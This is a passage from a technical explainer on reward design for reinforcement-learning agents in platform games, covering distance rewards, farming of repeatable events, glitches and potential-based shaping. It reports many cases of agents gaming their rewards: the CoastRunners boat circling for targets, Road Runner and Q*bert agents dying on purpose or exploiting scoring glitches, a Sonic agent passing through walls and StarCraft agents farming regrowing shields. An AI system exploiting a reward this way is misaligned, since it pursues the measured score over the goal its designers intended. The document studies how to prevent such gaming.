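The wall is harder. With γ = 0.99, an agent at tile 120 that goes back 20 tiles and returns loses about 3.3 in discounted reward, because the losses come before the gains that would cancel them. The 80 tiles beyond the wall add about 37, and the flag adds about 15. These figures leave out the steps spent on jumps. The detour is therefore worth about 49 in total, compared with 0 for staying at the wall, so the best policy takes it.

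But an agent that has never got past the wall has no experience of the 49. It has found that going left loses 3.3 if it comes straight back and 18 if it doesn't. Everything else it has learned so far also favors going right. If it presses right nine times out of ten, it will almost never drift 20 tiles back by accident.

**Change in the furthest point reached.** The agent receives 1 only when it gets further than before in that episode. It isn't penalized for going back or rewarded for covering the same ground again, so the detour is worth the full 52. Arimura and colleagues use a coarser version that gives a reward once for each new stretch of 16 tiles.

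This reward also makes exploring at the wall easier. The agent now gets zero reward everywhere behind it, so training doesn't push it back toward the wall. An agent that moved left or right with equal chance would reach a point 20 tiles back in about 420 steps on average, well within the time it has left. It would still have to find out what the springboard does.

The furthest point the agent has reached isn't visible on the screen. The same view of the same tile can therefore earn 1 on the first visit and 0 on the second, and the agent can't tell the two visits apart. Adding the furthest point to the agent's observations would solve this problem, which is similar to the one the hidden clock caused.

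### A wrong optimum and a trapped agent

An agent that paces at the wall needs a different remedy from one that stands there, although the two failures look similar. With the first reward and no discounting, the agent earns more by pacing than by a normal run to the flag. More training or better exploration will only make it pace more reliably, so the designer has to change the reward. With the signed reward, the standing agent is missing reward it could get. Better exploration could get it past the wall, and starting some episodes beyond the wall could also help.

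To tell whether the reward is wrong or the agent is trapped, the designer can play the level to the end, add up the reward, and compare the total with the agent's return. The reward is wrong if the agent's return is higher, and the agent is trapped if its return is lower.

A signed reward can move from one group to the other if the detour gets longer. On the invented level with γ = 0.99, standing still would be the best policy if the springboard were more than 62 tiles behind the wall. A longer level would raise this limit only slightly. Even if the path beyond the wall went on forever, a detour would be worthwhile under the distance reward only if walking back took fewer than 69 steps, the time it takes a reward to lose half its value at that discount factor. With γ = 0.999 the limit is about 693 steps. The furthest-point reward has no such limit, though discounting still makes the reward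 after a long detour very small.

### Agents stuck at pipes

The first walls in Super Mario Bros. are pipes. To clear a tall one, Mario has to hold the jump button for several steps in a row. A jump that falls short earns no distance reward, just like pushing against the pipe, so none of the three versions of the reward helps the agent until it first clears a tall pipe.

Folkers's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Backup policies for safe reinforcement learning in Mario*, describes agents that got stuck in this way. They trained on World 1-1 for up to 15,000 episodes with the default reward of gym-super-mario-bros. Their only two actions were to run right and to jump while running right. Policies often collapsed to choosing the same action practically every time, and Mario got stuck at the first or second pipe. Always choosing to jump didn't help, because the game needs the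 player to release the button between jumps, so Mario jumped once and then just ran.

Folkers mostly blames the learning algorithm, and the evidence supports this. An agent that picked between the two actions at random did surprisingly well, since it jumped about half the time. The trained agents got the same rewards and failed to improve on their starting level, which a better progress reward probably wouldn't have fixed.

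In another of Folkers's set-ups, the reward probably did contribute. Within 20 pixels of a pit or a Goomba, the game's basic walking enemy, a penalty for being close largely replaced the normal reward. At 10 pixels, the agent lost about 10 per step, and progress counted for a hundredth of its usual value. The agent learned to jump over the first Goomba and then push against a pipe until time ran out. It died less often than the other agents, which was the aim of the thesis, but it did so by avoiding the rest of the level. Folkers suggests that penalties from threats further on caused this behaviour.

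Sometimes the position reading stops measuring progress. *The First Setback*, an account of training an agent on the shooting game Contra, describes a reward based on how far the screen had scrolled. Combined with a penalty for idling and a reward for damaging the boss, it eventually worked on Level 1. On Level 2, the player moves into the screen through a series of rooms, and the scroll reading jumps by 256 at each new room. *The First Setback* points out that this makes a continuous distance reward meaningless. The agent would earn nothing inside a room, then a large reward on entering the next one. Even where the reading works, an agent can learn to head right instead of learning to reach the goal, as agents did in the platform game CoinRun.

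### The Sonic benchmark

Sonic the Hedgehog levels have loops, doors and long stretches where Sonic must move left to advance. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark built from 58 levels of three Sonic games, 47 for training and 11 for testing. An episode ends when Sonic passes a set horizontal position or loses a life, or after 4,500 steps (about five minutes).

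The reward has two parts. The first is the signed change in horizontal position, scaled so that reaching the end of any level earns 9,000 in total. The second is a bonus for completing the level, which starts at 1,000 and falls steadily to zero at step 4,500. Like the repair to the time penalty described earlier, the bonus rewards speed only when the agent finishes the level. Nichol and colleagues note that discounting may keep agents from using it. With γ = 0.99, the bonus of 667 for finishing at step 1,500 is worth less than a thousandth of a point at the first step.

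Distance makes up at least nine-tenths of the maximum score, so the score, like the default Mario reward, is a poor measure of completion. An agent could score 4,500 by finishing about half its episodes or by never getting past the middle.

Nichol and colleagues use Act 2 of Labyrinth Zone to show how the distance reward can mislead. Sonic first runs right and gains reward. He then has to go left, losing some of that reward, and turn right again before he passes his earlier best. An average player takes 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 steps, to get through the part where the total reward stays below that best. If half of that time is spent moving left at a similar speed, the leftward stretch takes 150 to 225 steps, well over the 69-step limit. An agent trained on the signed reward with γ = 0.99 would then get a higher discounted return by staying where it was.

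Nichol and colleagues therefore changed the training reward for their own agents to the furthest point reached. They report a sizable improvement but don't give a figure, and they point out that the new reward still gives the agent no information about when or how to go back.

"Gotta Learn Fast" tested three methods. Rainbow is an improved deep Q-network, and PPO is an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small updates. JERK is a short script that ignores the screen. It runs right, jumping at random, and goes left for 70 steps whenever 100 steps to the right have failed to raise its total reward. As training goes on, it spends more time replaying the action sequences that scored best. Each method had a million steps on each test level, or about 18 hours of play. Four people practiced for two hours on the training levels and then played each test level for one hour.

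| Player | Average score over the whole test | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,438 | not given |
| PPO, trained on other levels first | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Rainbow, trained on other levels first | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| Rainbow | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| JERK | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| PPO | 1,489 | 1,755 |

The first column includes the agents' clumsy early episodes, so it understates how well they played by the end. Even then, the best three averaged only about half the human score, and PPO without earlier training averaged less than a quarter.

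The averages also hide large differences between levels. On Act 2 of Green Hill Zone, PPO with earlier training scored 8,769, more than the human average of 8,166. On Act 1 of Hydrocity Zone, Rainbow ended at 867 in all six runs, including the three in which it had first trained on other levels, which suggests a barrier. One obstacle there is a door that opens only when Sonic jumps on a button, though Nichol and colleagues don't say whether the agents stopped at it. JERK, which has a built-in rule for going left, scored 3,896. Turning back may explain the higher score, but so may its exact record of what worked before.

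The training levels show the same split. A single PPO policy trained on all 47 scored above 9,000 on nine of them, which is possible only by finishing the level, and below 2,000 on another nine. The low scores included 1,338 on Act 2 of Labyrinth Zone, where Rainbow scored 1,421. Both agents had trained on that level with the furthest-point reward, which removes the penalty for going back, but this wasn't enough to make either of them go back.

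In April 2018, OpenAI opened a public contest based on the benchmark. It drew entries from 229 teams, and the final round used 11 new levels. According to OpenAI, the winning team scored 4,692 out of a possible 10,000, compared with 4,070 for OpenAI's pretrained PPO agent. The winners had added a reward for reaching screens that the agent hadn't seen before. This reward encourages exploring in any direction, including left, so it could help where a distance reward doesn't. But the team also gave the agent color images and more button combinations, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the reward.

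### Slipping through walls

An agent can also get past a wall in a way the level's designers never planned. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) shows a Sonic policy, trained with PPO, that learned to slip through the walls of a level to move right and score higher. OpenAI presents this as an exploit and an example of odd behavior caused by a reward.

Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* describes the agent's objective as raising its game score, for instance by defeating enemies and collecting rings. The benchmark rewarded neither. The "score" in OpenAI's account is the benchmark's own, which consists of distance and the completion bonus. Passing through a wall is a direct way to gain distance.

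Whether going through a wall counts as cheating depends on what the designer wanted. An agent that reaches the flag this way meets the goal in the note for the invented level, and does it faster. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, this isn't reward hacking, because the proxy reward and the true reward both go up. Many speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, would call it good play. They hunt for glitches like this one, and often keep separate rankings for runs that avoid them. According to Kotaku, players have used speedruns with software-assisted input to reproduce a scoring glitch that an agent found in the arcade game Q*bert.

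OpenAI had good reason to see the glitch differently, because it built the benchmark to measure how well agents carry skills over to new levels. Learning to use a gap in one particular wall helps little on a level without it. The benchmark's completion test wouldn't detect the glitch either. It checks only whether Sonic has passed a certain horizontal position, so an agent that got there through solid rock would count as having finished.

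A glitch can also lead away from the goal. Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario Bros. glitches* describes how a player in World 1-2 of Super Mario Bros. can stand on the pipe near the exit, duck, jump and drift right in mid-air to reach the Minus World. In the original version, the pipe at the end of the Minus World leads back to the start of the world. If the furthest point reset each time Mario entered an area, an agent there would earn the distance reward again on every lap and never reach a flag.

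If the note doesn't rule out glitches, a faster route through a wall counts as a success. A designer who objects to glitches should therefore say so in the note, for example by adding "without passing through solid ground", and should watch recordings of finished episodes as well as count them.

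## Rewarding coins, enemies and points

Designers also reward single events, such as taking a coin or defeating an enemy. These *event rewards* can teach skills that a distance reward doesn't cover, like hitting a block from below. They can also keep the agent from reaching the flag, because it can repeat some events to collect more reward.

### When repeating an event pays

Suppose the invented level has ten coins worth 3 each. On a clean run, the agent takes the first coin at step 20 and another every 25 steps after that. The first coin returns 20 steps after the agent takes it, but the other nine never return. Reaching the flag still adds 50, and there is no time penalty or distance reward.

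| Policy | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.999 | Return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take each coin once and finish | 80 | 65.3 | 14.2 |
| Stay at the first coin until the limit | 150 | 93.9 | 13.5 |

Without discounting, the agent earns almost twice as much by staying. Players call this *farming*. It needs an event that the agent can repeat, and repeating the event has to pay more than moving on. If the coin took 38 steps or more to return, finishing would earn more. (An agent that could see the clock would do both. It could take the first coin 38 times and still finish just before the limit, for a return of 191.)

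With a discount factor γ, a reward r that recurs every n steps is worth rγⁿ/(1 − γⁿ) to an agent that waits for it indefinitely. For this coin and γ = 0.99, this is 13.5. Finishing the level is worth slightly more, but only because the other nine coins arrive almost as often as the first one reappears. If we remove those nine, a clean run has a discounted return of 6.5, and the agent should stay at the coin. The incentive to farm is therefore strongest where the next stretch of the level offers little reward.

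The comparison also depends on how well the agent plays. Suppose the coin returns only every 50 steps, so that staying earns 60 with γ = 1 and a perfect run earns 80. If the agent takes half the coins and then dies in each failed attempt, that attempt earns 15 − 15 = 0. The agent then does better by staying at the coin until it can finish three attempts in four.

### Farming in other games

The well-known cases come from games outside the run-and-jump platform genre. In most of them, the researchers used the game's own score as the reward instead of designing event rewards for training.

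| Game | Type of game | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | Boat race | Game score |
| Road Runner | Side-scrolling chase | Game score |
| Q*bert | Hopping around a pyramid of cubes | Game score |
| NetHack | Dungeon exploration | Game score |
| StarCraft II combat | Battle between two small armies | Written by the researchers |

Road Runner is the closest to a platform game, but Super Mario Bros. also has a spot where players can farm points. In World 3-1, a player can earn points and then extra lives by repeatedly bouncing on a Koopa's shell against a staircase.

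**CoastRunners** gives points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress around it. According to *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more than human players on average.

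OpenAI notes that this was also more than the agent could have scored by completing the course normally, so the reward was wrong. But you couldn't find the fault by looking at the scoring rule alone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behavior, argues that the boat probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or the course had no lagoon.

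In **Road Runner**, the player runs from Wile E. Coyote. *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021) lists 100 points for picking up birdseed and 1,000 for getting the Coyote run over by a car. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes how agents learn to kill themselves at a precise moment to repeat part of Level 1, where they earn more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

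Unlike the boat, this agent is stuck in what Saunders and colleagues call a local optimum, where small changes to the policy lower the score although a very different policy would score higher. The agent would gain by moving on if it could already play Level 2 well, but it gets little practice there because it keeps returning to Level 1.

Saunders and colleagues penalized dying in Road Runner by much more than an agent could earn in an episode, which should have removed the incentive to die. Deaths on Level 1 became far less common than without the penalty, but their rate didn't appear to be falling to zero. In Pong, where they penalized moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, they attributed a similar result to forgetting. Once the agent had learned to avoid the penalty, it seldom experienced it, and the probability of the forbidden action sometimes rose back to 0.3. They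 didn't run the same test on Road Runner, so the cause there is less certain.

In **Q\*bert**, the player clears a level by hopping on cubes to change their color. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy. This method tests about 800 slightly altered copies of a neural network at a time and combines the 50 that score best. It differs from most reinforcement learning, but it also searches for behavior that earns a high score.

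One Q\*bert agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn another life, so it could repeat the cycle.

This was possible because Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode continue through several lives so that agents could learn strategies spanning more than one. If the episode had ended at the first death, the agent could have collected the points for only one such jump.

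Another Q\*bert agent found the scoring glitch that speedrunners later reproduced. After finishing the first level, it hopped around seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the next level, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The agent couldn't do this reliably and scored low in 22 of 30 test games. Its average was still 263,242, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 for the other two training runs with the same method. An average score can therefore fail to show both that an agent is using an exploit and how often the exploit fails.

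In a simpler example from the same study, the agent playing Alien picked up an item that made it invincible, went to where enemies appear, and collected points for killing each new one. It couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out.

### NetHack and a disputed case

**NetHack** is a text-based game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon of about 50 levels and return to the surface. Agents almost never win, so researchers often reward them for their score instead, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold and go deeper.

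Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there instead of working toward the goal. But the organisers, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that the top three entries were hand-coded programs, and they describe keeping agents on the upper levels as an intentional restriction. So programmers deliberately built in at least some of this camping.

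The contest's ranking encouraged programs to stay near the surface. Hambro and colleagues ranked entries by the number of games won, then by median score. Nobody won a game, so the median score decided the order. The contest also rotated the starting characters, which made it worthwhile to protect the weak ones, and the upper levels have fewer dangerous monsters. Some programs ended an episode once they had enough points, to save time. But characters that don't explore run out of food, and many fainted and starved.

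According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winning program stayed on the first dungeon level until its character reached experience level 8, and then descended quickly. Staying also prepared the character for the descent, and many human players of role-playing games would do the same.

There is also some evidence that agents trained with the score as their reward don't necessarily camp. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), agents playing the monk reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. The paper still expresses doubt that the score is enough to train an agent to win.

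Higher scores go with winning over a long enough game. Hambro and colleagues put the average score of a winning human game at 6.98 million, compared with a median of 5,300 for the best program in the contest. But a weak player can earn points most safely near the surface, and some experts deliberately keep their scores low while winning. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses the change in score as its reward, but its main result is a separate measure of progress through the game.

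### Shields that grow back

The StarCraft case is the most relevant for someone writing a new reward, because the researchers chose the reward terms. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. The formula in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives agents a reward for the damage they do, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning.

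Some enemy units have shields on top of their health. *SMAClite* (2023) explains that attackers have to bring a unit's shield down to zero before they can damage its health, and that the shield regenerates after a period without damage. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to exploit this by damaging the shields, waiting for them to recover, and damaging them again, even when they could have killed the unit.

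If damage to shields counts at the same rate as damage to health, damaging ten regrown shield points earns as much reward as a kill. Killing a unit also stops agents from earning more reward from its shields. The team later patched the exploit, though Samvelyan's account gives no figures for how much reward agents earned by repeatedly damaging regrown shields or how often they did it.

### Event rewards in a rebuilt World 1-1

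Event rewards worked much better in Ponnock and Ho's 2026 study of Super Mario Bros. Their full reward had seven terms.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reach the flag | 100 |
| Die | −50 |
| Step to the right | 0.5 |
| Stand still | −0.1 |
| Break a brick | 1 |
| Hit a question block | 3 |
| Stomp an enemy | 5 |

The deep Q-network's win rate rose from 10.6% to 93.4% when Ponnock and Ho added blocks to the bare level, rewarded the agent for hitting them, and included nearby blocks in its observations. On the full level, with 17 enemies, the four algorithms behaved differently. Q-learning and SARSA update their estimates after every step, while the Monte Carlo agent updates only after the episode ends, using the whole return.

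| Algorithm | Wins | Bricks per episode | Question blocks | Enemies | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 94.9% | 4.05 | 5.20 | 3.28 | 173.9 |
| Q-learning | 86.5% | 1.33 | 3.96 | 3.76 | 173.3 |
| SARSA | 84.4% | 1.52 | 3.48 | 3.78 | 167.2 |
| Deep Q-network | 76.4% | 0.39 | 4.60 | 1.38 | 159.4 |

The Monte Carlo agent hit the most blocks and won most often, so collecting rewards didn't keep it from finishing. Ponnock and Ho describe its block-hitting as a richer strategy with a higher return, but their results don't support this very well. On the level with blocks but no enemies, the Monte Carlo agent and SARSA both won nearly every episode. The Monte Carlo agent earned about 7 more from blocks, yet its average return was 5.5 lower.

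It probably lost the difference to penalties for standing still, the only ones left once both agents reach the flag. The same seems to have happened on the full level. The Monte Carlo agent gained at least 12 more than Q-learning from extra wins and events, but its return was only 0.6 higher. At 0.1 per step, that suggests it stood still for well over 100 more steps per episode. An agent that collects more isn't necessarily using its time well, even when, as here, it isn't farming rewards.

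The deep Q-network stomped few enemies, which Ponnock and Ho attribute to excessive caution. The reward encourages some caution, because a stomp adds 5, while a death subtracts 50 and forfeits the 100 for the flag. Without discounting, a stomp is worth attempting only if it adds less than about 3 percentage points to the risk of dying.

### Why farming had little room

Mario couldn't move left in this version of the game, so he couldn't return to a block or an enemy once he had passed it. Bricks break when he hits them, and the number of enemies is fixed. Ponnock and Ho don't say whether a question block could give a reward more than once, but the agents averaged fewer than seven hits per episode, so they didn't stand under one and keep jumping.

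Even a block that gave rewards forever might not have kept the agents there. A jump takes at least six steps, so hitting the block would earn no more than 0.5 per step, before subtracting the penalty for standing still. Walking right also earns 0.5 per step and leads to the flag.

Ponnock and Ho instead credit the size of the distance reward. They set it at 0.5 so that crossing the level would matter about as much as winning, and write that this prevents the agent from dying immediately or farming the distance reward. Every run used the same value, so they didn't test the claim. It's also doubtful. With γ = 0.99, standing still forever returns −10 and dying returns −50, so an agent has no reason to die early, whatever the distance reward is. The agent also couldn't farm the distance reward, whatever its size, because it couldn't move left.

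In the level-order experiment described earlier, Ponnock and Ho also trained the Monte Carlo agent on ten random arrangements of the six segments, with five runs each. It won 89.0% of episodes on average, compared with 94.7% in the original order, and took about 600 more episodes to reach a win rate of 80%.

The best and worst random orders were identical except that two neighboring segments were swapped. The agent won 95.2% of the time when a segment with gaps and blocks came before one with nine Goombas, and 64.5% when the Goombas came first. About half of that drop came from a single run that failed almost completely, so five runs per order aren't enough to measure the effect precisely.

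Ponnock and Ho also say that the original order was the only one without such a failure. But only one of the 50 runs on random orders failed, so nine of the ten random orders had none either. There is still fairly strong evidence that the original order suits this agent, particularly compared with the reversed order.

### Rewarding the agent's actions

A reward for pressing a certain button is even easier to repeat than a reward for a coin. Lee (2023) tested rewards of this kind in *Adapting Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Boss Fights in Hollow Knight*. The game is a platformer, but the agent only had to beat one boss, not cross a level. It received a reward of 1,000 for winning. Lee compared this with rewards for steps toward winning, such as reducing the boss's health, and with rewards for behavior that might be useful, such as certain actions.

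Agents rewarded for useful behavior alone settled on a policy that didn't focus on winning. The same happened when Lee added the reward of 1,000 for a win. Agents that received all three kinds of reward did well. Overall, Lee found that shaping could help early in training but didn't improve the final result.

The reward of 1,000 for winning evidently wasn't enough to keep the agents pursuing the goal. An agent that seldom wins is little influenced by a large reward for winning, but it can start collecting small rewards for individual actions in the first episode.

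### Removing the incentive

The most direct fix is to **reward each item only once**. If the returning coin on the invented level gives a reward only the first time, staying beside it earns 3 and finishing earns 80. The record of what the agent has collected must last the whole episode. In Road Runner, for example, it must persist after the agent dies, or the agent could still replay Level 1 for points. The agent should also be able to observe which items still give a reward, for the same reason that it should observe the furthest point it has reached.

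Health and shields need a slightly different rule, because they change gradually. The designer can give a reward only when an enemy's combined health and shields reach a new low. Alternatively, the designer can subtract as much reward when a shield regrows as the agent received for damaging it, so that a full cycle of damage and regrowth adds up to zero if rewards aren't discounted. This second rule is close to potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a potential function and leaves the best policy unchanged.

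A designer who can't identify individual items can **cap the total**. With a cap of 30 on coin rewards, an agent that stays at the first coin earns at most 30 on the invented level, while one that finishes still earns 80. The agent may still wait at that coin until it reaches the cap and then move on, so the cap is better at getting the agent to finish than at getting it to finish quickly.

Clipping each reward to between −1 and 1, which is common in Atari training, doesn't cap the total reward and can make farming worse. On the invented level, a coin and the flag would each be worth 1, so the agent would earn 50 by staying and 11 by finishing. Clipping also limits the penalties a designer can use to prevent this. Saunders and colleagues point out that with clipped rewards in Space Invaders, they couldn't make a penalty larger than everything else the agent might earn.

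The remaining option is to **make completion outweigh everything the agent can collect**. With γ = 1, a flag reward above 120 is enough to make finishing better than staying at the returning coin. Discounting makes this harder. If that coin is the only one on the level and γ = 0.99, the flag has to be worth more than about 136, or about 1,700 on a level twice as long. The results from Road Runner and Hollow Knight suggest that a large reward doesn't guarantee the right behavior, even when it makes that behavior optimal.

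The better default is therefore to reward each event only once and keep the reward small. The size of the reward matters even when the agent can't farm it. With γ = 1, an agent gains from taking a coin worth 3 at the edge of a pit even at a risk of death of up to 3% to 5%, depending on how many coins are left. Taking ten coins with a 3% risk each would reduce the completion rate to 74%. If each coin were worth 0.3, the agent would accept a risk of less than 0.5%.

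## Writing progress as a change in potential

Subtracting reward when a shield regrows works because each gain has a matching loss. Applying the same idea to every state of a game gives a kind of shaping reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Researchers developed it partly in response to earlier failures, including one with an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

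Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle where it approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

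Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and the goal after the last. Every ordinary step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, it can eventually collect more by repeating this than by finishing. Rewarding only steps to the right has the same fault.

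If a step back also loses the extra 3, going forward and back returns −2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

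F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This extra reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. That holds for almost any function Φ, even a bad guess at how promising each state is.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every state between the first and the last, which leaves

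γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence where it starts, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every policy's return then changes by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking. Near-optimal policies therefore also stay near-optimal, as Klassen notes in the slides.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that individual steps of a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, even though no policy can raise its return by looping. This slightly corrects the summary people sometimes give, that "a loop earns no shaping reward".

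Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F can't be written in this form, there are some rules of movement and some goal reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one. This result assumes that F depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and that it must be safe whatever the game's rules and goal reward are.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, reach the same conclusion for endless, discounted tasks, while letting the designer know in advance that certain moves are impossible. They require only that wherever two next states are possible, the agent could have different actions that lead to them. The converse still applies to a whole family of possible games, so a reward that fails the test loses the guarantee but may do no harm on a particular level.

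### The missing discount factor

The signed distance reward, x′ − x, looks like a change in potential with Φ = x, but it lacks the γ. We can split it into the safe form and a remainder:

x′ − x = (γx′ − x) + (1 − γ)x′.

The remainder is an additional reward that grows with the agent's position. If γ = 0.99 and the agent stands still at tile 120, the signed reward is 0, while the safe form gives −1.2. The agent in effect receives 1.2 per step more than the theorem allows. If it stands there forever, the discounted surplus adds up to 120, equal to the distance it has covered.

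The surplus explains why a long detour can stop being worthwhile at the wall on the invented level. Suppose the springboard were 100 tiles behind the wall instead of 20. With γ = 0.99 and the signed reward, going back for it and then finishing the level would be worth about 30 less than staying put. With the safe form, it would be worth about 3 more, which is the discounted value of the flag, and a detour of any length that fits within the time limit would still be worthwhile.

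The surplus shrinks to 0.12 per step with γ = 0.999 and disappears with γ = 1. The γ in the formula must match the one the learning algorithm uses, which is easy to forget when the reward and the algorithm are in separate files. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) finds no such guarantee for rewards generated by language models, partly because nothing requires these rewards to include the discount correction.

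### Why the potential must be zero at the end

Platform episodes end, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the sum. Its value depends on where the episode stops, which the agent can influence.

Suppose Φ is the tile number and γ = 1. One policy always dies at tile 150. Another reaches the flag in half its episodes and dies at tile 10 in the rest. As before, the reward is 50 for reaching the flag and −15 for dying.

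| Policy | Goal reward alone | Shaped, Φ kept at the end | Shaped, Φ = 0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dies at tile 150 | −15 | 135 | −15 |
| Reaches the flag half the time | 17.5 | 122.5 | 17.5 |

If the potential keeps its value when the episode ends, the agent that dies at tile 150 keeps the 150 points for getting there, and the policy that never finishes earns the higher return.

Discounting can even make dying early return more than finishing the level. With γ = 0.99 and a hazard at tile 110, dying there after 115 steps returns about 30, while a clean run to the flag returns about 20. The leftover credit loses value with every step, and the detour after the hazard adds steps.

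*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that setting Φ to zero wherever an episode stops restores the guarantee. In its example, one ending has no reward and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If those potentials are not set to zero, the agent prefers the ending with no reward at any discount factor above about 0.1.

In earlier work, Grześ suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step. He now rejects this because it lets the agent keep the potential of the state just before the end. An agent that dies at tile 150 would keep 150 points. The final step needs a shaping reward, calculated with Φ(s′) = 0.

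At γ = 1, the potential at the end of an episode can have any value, as long as it is the same for every ending. With discounting, a positive value would favor ending sooner and a negative value would favor ending later, so zero is the safe choice.

### What the last reward looks like

Setting the final potential to zero makes the last shaping reward −Φ(s), which can look like a bug. The table shows the shaping reward alone, with γ = 0.99, for two potentials that differ only in whether the designer counts tiles from the start or from the flag.

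| Move | x′ − x | Safe form, Φ = x | Safe form, Φ = x − 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step right from tile 150 | 1 | −0.51 | 1.49 |
| Stand still at tile 150 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Step left from tile 150 | −1 | −2.49 | −0.49 |
| Die at tile 150 | 0 | −150 | 50 |
| Step from tile 199 to the flag | 1 | −199 | 1 |

With Φ = x, the agent's last reward, including the goal rewards, is −165 for dying at tile 150 and −149 for reaching the flag, so the agent appears to be punished for succeeding. With Φ = x − 200, the same two events give 35 and 51, so it appears to be rewarded for dying.

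Neither is a mistake. With Φ = x and γ = 1, an agent that reaches the flag has collected 199 for distance. The last step subtracts that 199 and adds 50, so the episode returns 50, the same as without shaping. Grześ describes the zero potential as neutralising whatever the agent accumulated on the way.

Policies also rank in the same order under both potentials. Changing from Φ = x to Φ = x − 200 adds 2 to every ordinary step and 200 to the last one. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 2 per step forever has a discounted value of 200, the same as the amount added to the last step, so the agent gains nothing by prolonging the episode or cutting it short. Adding a constant to each step without the 200 on the last step changes which policy is best, as the experiments with constant rewards in gridworlds showed.

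Designers can easily overlook timeouts. Suppose γ = 0.999 and the code sets Φ to zero at deaths and at the flag but not at the time limit. An agent that runs to the wall and waits there until step 1,000 keeps credit worth 44 when discounted to the start of the level, which is more than the 39 that a clean run to the flag is worth.

The exception is when the learning algorithm treats a cut as an interruption, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for limits that aren't part of the game. The potential should then keep its ordinary value at the cut. The algorithm adds its estimate of the return from that state onward. Because this estimate includes the shaping, it is already lower by Φ(s′), which cancels the Φ(s′) in the last shaping reward. Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract the credit twice.

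### The default Mario reward

The reward in gym-super-mario-bros meets neither condition. Its distance term is the change in x, with no discount factor. Tile 120 is 1,920 pixels from the start, so with γ = 0.99 an agent standing there in effect receives 19.2 more per step than it would with the discount. The clock penalty averages less than 0.2 per step, assuming about six steps per clock unit. The package also doesn't subtract the accumulated distance reward when the episode ends, so an agent that dies at tile 150 loses 15 but keeps the 2,400 it earned for distance.

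The converse doesn't make this reward wrong for World 1-1, but nobody should expect it to work on a level that doubles back.

Anyone repairing the reward has to calculate the shaping outside the package, because the package's clip would turn a final reward of −2,400 into −15. *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym* lists Mario's position, which the calculation needs, among the values the package returns at every step.

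In its safe form, the distance reward doesn't affect which policy is best, so only the clock and the death penalty do. On the invented level with γ = 1, a clean run of 250 steps would return about −42 from the clock, while falling into the first pit would return about −17, so falling would score higher. The default distance reward had compensated for the lack of a flag reward. A designer must therefore add a reward for reaching the flag before making the distance reward safe.

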